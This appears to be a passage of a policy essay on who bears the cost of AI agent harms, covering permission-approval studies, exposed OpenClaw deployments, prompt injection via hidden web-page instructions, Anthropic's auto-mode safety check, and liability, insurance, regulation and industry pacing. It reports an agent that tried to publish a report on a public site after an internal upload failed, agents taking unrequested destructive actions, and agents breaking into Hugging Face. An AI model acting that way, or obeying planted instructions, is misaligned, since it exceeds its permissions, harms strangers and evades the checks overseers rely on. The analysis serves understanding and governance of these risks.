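The two lowest shares come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests, one day's worth in the example.

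Those rates probably understate what a careful reader can do. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and many presumably clicked without reading. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, since the company was about to replace it with an automatic check.

Even a careful reader can't judge a request that doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine and takes five seconds to read, but it authorises whatever the script contains, which takes longer to read.

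### How often people approve without reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Someone who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention when they expect their answer to matter. In a quarter of interactive sessions, the user has turned the requests off from the start.

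People describe their own habits more favorably. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found the same drift in usage data. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

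Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was almost the same (61%) among developers who carefully checked the code their agents wrote, so checking the code doesn't carry over to checking the actions that produced it.

Developers who knew about the risk weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. People more willing to report such incidents or practices in a survey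 may also be more willing to admit approving things without close review, which could contribute to the difference.

Herley could take this as support, since these users know what can go wrong and still decide that reading isn't worth their time. But his defence applies better to the losses users bear themselves than to those they cause others, and two of the survey's results concern other people. The action that developers most often approved without close review was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which is how an agent reaches strangers. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

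### Exposed and outdated agents

OpenClaw became popular in the last week of January 2026. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of publicly reachable copies grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that the program by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and that its documentation recommends a protected connection for remote use. Most of the exposed copies still required an access token, a kind of password.

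In February the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw and judged 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that an attacker could have taken complete control of the host system in 12,812 cases.

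It is unclear whether the problem then shrank. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's February count of 135,000 with the 63,070 copies that a Censys search found on 31 March, and credits publicity with halving the number. But the two companies scan differently, and Censys' own count had almost tripled since January, though its two searches also differed. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 in late March. As CyberDesserts notes, an agent also disappears from every count when its operator closes the exposed connection, which does not necessarily make the agent any safer.

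Most of the copies SecurityScorecard found were running versions older than the 29 January release, which fixed several serious flaws. Beattie and colleagues found that 10 or 30 days after release is a good time to patch, so a few weeks' delay isn't necessarily neglect. But here waiting was dangerous even for operators who hadn't exposed their agents to the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could use the operator's browser to steal the agent's access token. The page could then connect to the agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands.

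Longer delays are common with similar software. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. At most 2.9% of the internet addresses that ran outdated versions upgraded in place. Ollama isn't an agent, but the people who run it are probably similar to those who run agents.

An attacker who takes over an exposed agent can add the machine it runs on to a botnet, as happens with hijacked cameras. The attacker may also get the operator's mailbox and passwords through the agent, and could then deceive anyone who trusts the operator. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of servers that supply tools to agents, found 687 tools that let anyone who connected run commands without a password. It compares these tools to the insecure devices that became the Mirai botnet. Many came from individual developers who were experimenting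 and got no warning during set-up.

### Harm without a break-in

An AI agent can harm strangers while following its operator's instructions, whereas a neglected router harms them only after an attacker takes it over. One agent at Anthropic couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded and the report had contained customers' details, those customers would have been harmed without any attacker being involved.

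An attacker can also steer an agent without breaking into anything, by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), this is most dangerous when the agent can see private data, reads material from outside, and can send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that handles someone's email meets all three conditions. A web page with hidden instructions works on every vulnerable agent that visits it, with no extra effort from the attacker. Florêncio and Herley's reasons for thinking that most careless people escape harm don't apply to attacks that spread so easily.

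There is no good estimate of how often operators' agents harm strangers, so E, the loss to third parties, is even less certain here than it was for botnets. The best-documented break-ins by agents happened in developers' own tests. Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety system had flagged as suspicious. Of those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a working database. The rate for all sessions is presumably far lower, and much of the damage would fall on the operator or the operator's employer.

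When an AI agent harms strangers, several parties may share the responsibility. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions and sends a client list to a criminal. The operator gave the agent the list, the developer trained a model that obeyed the instructions, and the supplier let somebody tamper with its page. Say the clients lose $900, and any one of the three could have prevented this for $400. Prevention is worthwhile, but if each party expects to pay a third of the damages, it will not spend $400 to save $300. So nobody prevents the loss, although each would have if it had expected to pay the full $900.

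Dividing the cost fairly would require a record of what the agent read and did. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a record "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data to the effect of the action. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, the main evidence may be that the operator clicked "approve", which means little if the request hid what the action would do.

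### Safer defaults

A developer can spare operators most of this work by choosing better default settings. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automatic check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the operator's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

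In the experiment with the planted commands, the check blocked 89% of them and let through only six that a tester had refused. In the example of the 50 daily requests, an operator who relied on a check that good would avoid 89% of the harm with almost no effort. Reading every request perfectly would be better only if the year's accident did more than about 230 hours' worth of damage in total, counting everyone affected. Even operators who don't care about strangers could accept this arrangement, because it saves them time too.

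The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, though it paid outsiders to attack the check. One of them, Apollo Research, found that the check still missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks after improvements. Manually approved sessions contained serious unrequested harm more than twice as often as auto mode sessions, but operators chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run longer, which could tempt it to make the check too lenient.

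Operators lose some control under this arrangement. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents said they refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Operators can still decide each time, since they can change modes with a keystroke and Anthropic doesn't change a default they have set. In auto mode, however, the check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. An operator with a good reason to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

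Giving people more control over an agent wouldn't necessarily make it safer. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. For most rules, participants chose "ask", which put the decision off until they were busy.

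A shared check brings the same risk of correlated losses as shared software, since a trick that gets past one programmer's check will probably get past the others'. But Anthropic can also correct the fault for all of them at once.

A strict default doesn't help if it stops people from doing what they want. Censys and *ASTELD* describe OpenClaw's default as safe, although Techzine reports that the program was open to the internet from the start. Tens of thousands of operators exposed it anyway, some by mistake and some because they wanted to use their assistant from elsewhere. Claude Code used to ask about everything by default, and operators responded by switching that off. An easy and secure way to reach an assistant remotely would probably have protected more OpenClaw operators than another warning.

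Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That needn't take 25 hours a year. In a study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions agents take through its programming interface, and estimated that 0.8% are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, 146 of the 18,250 yearly requests in the example would be irreversible, and spending a minute on each would take less than two and a half hours. For an operator whose agent can email customers or change a hospital's software, the effort is a poor excuse for approving those requests unread.

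## Who could be made to bear the cost of unsafe AI?

Four arrangements could make a developer take strangers' losses into account. Courts can make the developer pay after harm occurs, an insurer can charge it for the risk in advance, a regulator can require safeguards, or rival developers can agree to adopt them together.

### Damages and the size of the firm

Tort law lets victims claim compensation for harm, but American victims usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a test that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost it less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This test is close to Herley's inequality with harm to strangers included. The developer that refused a $1 billion delay worth $2.2 billion to society would be negligent under this test. If it expected to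 pay all the victims, it would choose the delay.

Liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call a firm that can't "judgment-proof". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, its victims can't collect more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse a $2 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk.

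The limit also affects which safeguards a developer chooses. A measure that cut an accident's damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save society $7 billion on average but save the developer nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

Another gap in negligence law is that courts usually ask how carefully a firm did something and rarely whether it should have done it at all. Suppose that after every reasonable test a model still has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm, and that releasing it is worth $300 million. The expected harm is $500 million, so the developer shouldn't release it, but a court might find no negligence. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been, so it would hold the model back. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which American law already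 subjects to strict liability. But a developer receives only part of a model's benefits. If customers gain another $1 billion from the model, strict liability could stop a release whose total benefits exceed its expected harm.

Victims must also show who caused the harm. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* (The Brighter Side of News) describes communication professor Martin Hilbert's proposal to trace responsibility through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. That would help when an agent leaks a client list, for example, if someone kept a record of what the agent did.

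### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could compensate the victims. He would therefore let courts award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's own loss, when a developer causes a smaller harm that nearly became a disaster.

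Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a fault. Each year, the fault has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $100 million and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $1 billion a year, but the developer would bear only $100 million of that because it can't pay more than it is worth. Punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to cover the remaining $900 million a year. Since that accident happens about once in 20 years, the award must be 20 times $900 million, or $18 billion.

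The proposal fails if disasters come without warning. If the smaller accident had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer is worth. On these figures, the developer could pay the award only if the smaller accident were at least nine times as likely as the disaster. Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large incidents only where smaller, more likely ones accompany them. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do great damage would not produce those smaller incidents.

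A developer might also prevent the near misses without making the disaster any less likely. In the example, a fix that prevented 90% of the small accidents in this way would save the developer more than $800 million a year but save society only $4.5 million. Weil acknowledges the problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the risks of near misses and disaster rise and fall together.

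Courts would then have to estimate a connection that nobody has measured. If the chance of disaster in the example were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the correct award would be $180 million instead of $18 billion. Herley's objection to arguing from unmeasured worst cases also applies here.

American courts may not be allowed to make such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, which would add only $45 million a year to the developer's expected loss.

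The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Amodei wrote that the economic damage was minimal, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ordinary compensation for the break-in would be small, so it would give OpenAI almost no reason to prevent the larger event.

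Liability also doesn't cover the harm a developer does by speeding up its rivals. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concludes that if a lab's advance leads others to move faster and take less care, courts couldn't properly make the first lab pay for the results. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

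Lawmakers have recently proposed simpler changes. Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A draft of another American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Amodei wants to keep the existing standard of reasonable care but opposes letting a company escape liability merely because it complied with safety law. In Tsoy's model, new liability of this kind increases safety training only if training can prevent most of the harm.

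The EU, by contrast, withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. The EU's new product liability rules remain, but they don't cover a business that loses money because of somebody else's AI agent.

### Paying for the risk in advance

A developer that can't pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a yearly insurance premium. If the law required the $100 billion developer to insure against its 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, ten times the expected loss it faces without insurance. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $5 billion a year.

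But the insurer has to be able to see the safeguard. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without it, and the insured developer has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which could lose its $100 billion. Economists call this moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but didn't fund the research. He argues that insurance can help only where something already makes firms too careless, and only if insurers correct that carelessness faster than their cover adds to it. He sees less room for improvement in accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the firm already fears losing their business.

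Trout attributes carelessness in frontier AI partly to the race between developers and the reputation they share, both already described. He adds that safety research has high upfront costs while competitors share its benefits, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Insurers can price each developer's risk separately, inspect its work, leave it to bear part of any loss, or refuse cover. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But Trout's paper also describes insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. How well insurers do depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

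Trout concludes that the market won't produce useful insurance for frontier AI on its own. He recommends a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, but not against routine ones. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer insured by its own subsidiary hasn't passed the risk to anyone else. He also thinks insurance works best where the law makes one party liable without proof of fault.

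A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its prices to keep clients, and could recover the cost of research that helps them all. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to monitor the others' safety. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. After a serious accident at one reactor, every reactor operator must contribute to the compensation, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that total, so operators don't pay for damage beyond it.

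An AI mutual with half a dozen members would have little money compared with a $1 trillion loss, and a flaw in a widely used method could affect several members at once. The premium also depends on the same unmeasured probability as Weil's damages. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% rather than 1%, the fair premium is $1 billion rather than $10 billion. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

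### Rules, and what it costs to break them

Before anyone gets hurt, a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test, so the developer's assets matter much less than they do after a disaster.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes and take the model off the EU market.

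In the United States, the main binding rules come from the states. *United States*, Jonathan Tam's survey of these rules, describes California's requirement to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

| Measure | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible loss of the EU market |
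| California's frontier AI act, since January 2026 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody | No legal penalty |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. The fine alone would justify a $1 billion safeguard only if the developer thought it would otherwise have more than a two-thirds chance of paying it. Losing the EU market would probably be worse. The state fines are tiny compared with the value of an early release, so state laws may matter more for the information they reveal. A bad audit in Illinois, for example, could be used in court as evidence of negligence.

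The Commission's powers have limits too. Jahangir asks whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the Act. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the 2026 break-ins happened at that stage.

The White House accord covers training. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method,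 so each company can look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client.

The accord has gained some deadlines since then. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and that they "will aim" to hold a board review by the same date. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's anger, and one that falsely claims to have met it could face a lawsuit from investors.

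Audits also depend on what a company shows the auditor. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to keep an unwilling company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own separate policy.

Three bills in Congress would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

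Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so these bills would need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

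### Can rivals agree to slow down?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement in support.

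Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Their position could instead be a coordination problem, like that of the two neighbours who would each buy protection if they trusted the other to buy it. The next table uses invented figures to show one company's expected loss when it has a single rival.

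| One company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $10 billion | $45 billion |
| Race | $15 billion or $5 billion | $30 billion |

Whether an agreement to slow down holds depends on what a company gets by racing while its rival slows down. The racing company takes some of its rival's customers, but it may also cause a disaster. If it expects to lose $15 billion overall, neither company has a reason to break the agreement, and a public letter might be enough to reassure them both. If it expects to lose only $5 billion, each would race, and both would lose $30 billion.

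Inspection can turn the second case into the first. Suppose a company that breaks the agreement gets caught, with probability d, early enough for its rival to start racing too. Cheating then costs the company 5 × (1 − d) + 30 × d billion dollars on average. That is more than the $10 billion cost of keeping the agreement if d is above 20%, so inspection can work without catching every violation.

Under Amodei's September proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access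 without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators with less access are less likely to catch a breach.

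Amodei's November essay discusses legislation that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. A month before the essay, the company had been circulating a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

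Competition law is a further obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products can break it even when their motive is safety. This is presumably why Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support.

The main argument against pacing is that rivals abroad would keep going. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies slowed to two-thirds of their normal speed and Chinese companies didn't slow at all, a 12-month lead would last 36 months. The Americans would make 24 months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain 12 months for safety work. At half speed the lead would last only 24 months, and the gain would again be 12 months. However much American companies slow down, the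 extra time before China catches up equals the lead they began with, which is usually less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Amodei believes it partly does, and wants stricter controls on chip exports, model theft and distillation (training one model on another's answers). These might lengthen the American lead, but they make China less likely to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

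Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban that bound only American companies would leave open what China would do.

### Small harms, traceable harms and catastrophes

| | Small and frequent | Large but traceable | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Weak when each victim loses too little to sue | Effective up to the value of the firm | Effective only if near misses come first |
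| Insurance | Adds little, because the firm can pay | Lets victims collect more than the firm owns | Charges for part of the risk, if the law requires cover |
| Rules and audits | Effective where regulators can count failures | Effective if inspectors find the fault first | Can act in time, if officials choose the right rule |
| Agreement among rivals | Rarely necessary | Useful when a careful firm would lose business | Necessary when no firm will slow down alone |

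The difficulty with small harms is getting victims to claim compensation. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people $20 each, hardly anyone will go to court, even though the total loss is $20 million. A regulator or a group lawsuit can collect the whole sum. Because such failures are common, they are also easy to measure, as Herley demands.

Liability works best for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if the damage is large enough to justify a lawsuit. The victim is a company with lawyers, computer records show which agents were responsible, and the developer can pay. Insurance becomes important when the damage approaches the developer's value.

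A true catastrophe may leave no court, no insurer and nobody to compensate, so only measures that change a developer's behaviour beforehand are useful. Rules have an advantage over damages and premiums here, because a regulator can require a specific precaution without first pricing the whole risk. For example, a rule that agents must not reach the open internet during hacking tests might cost the industry $100 million a year. If the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion, the rule is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. A slowdown that cost $50 billion a year would have to lower it by more than 5 percentage points.
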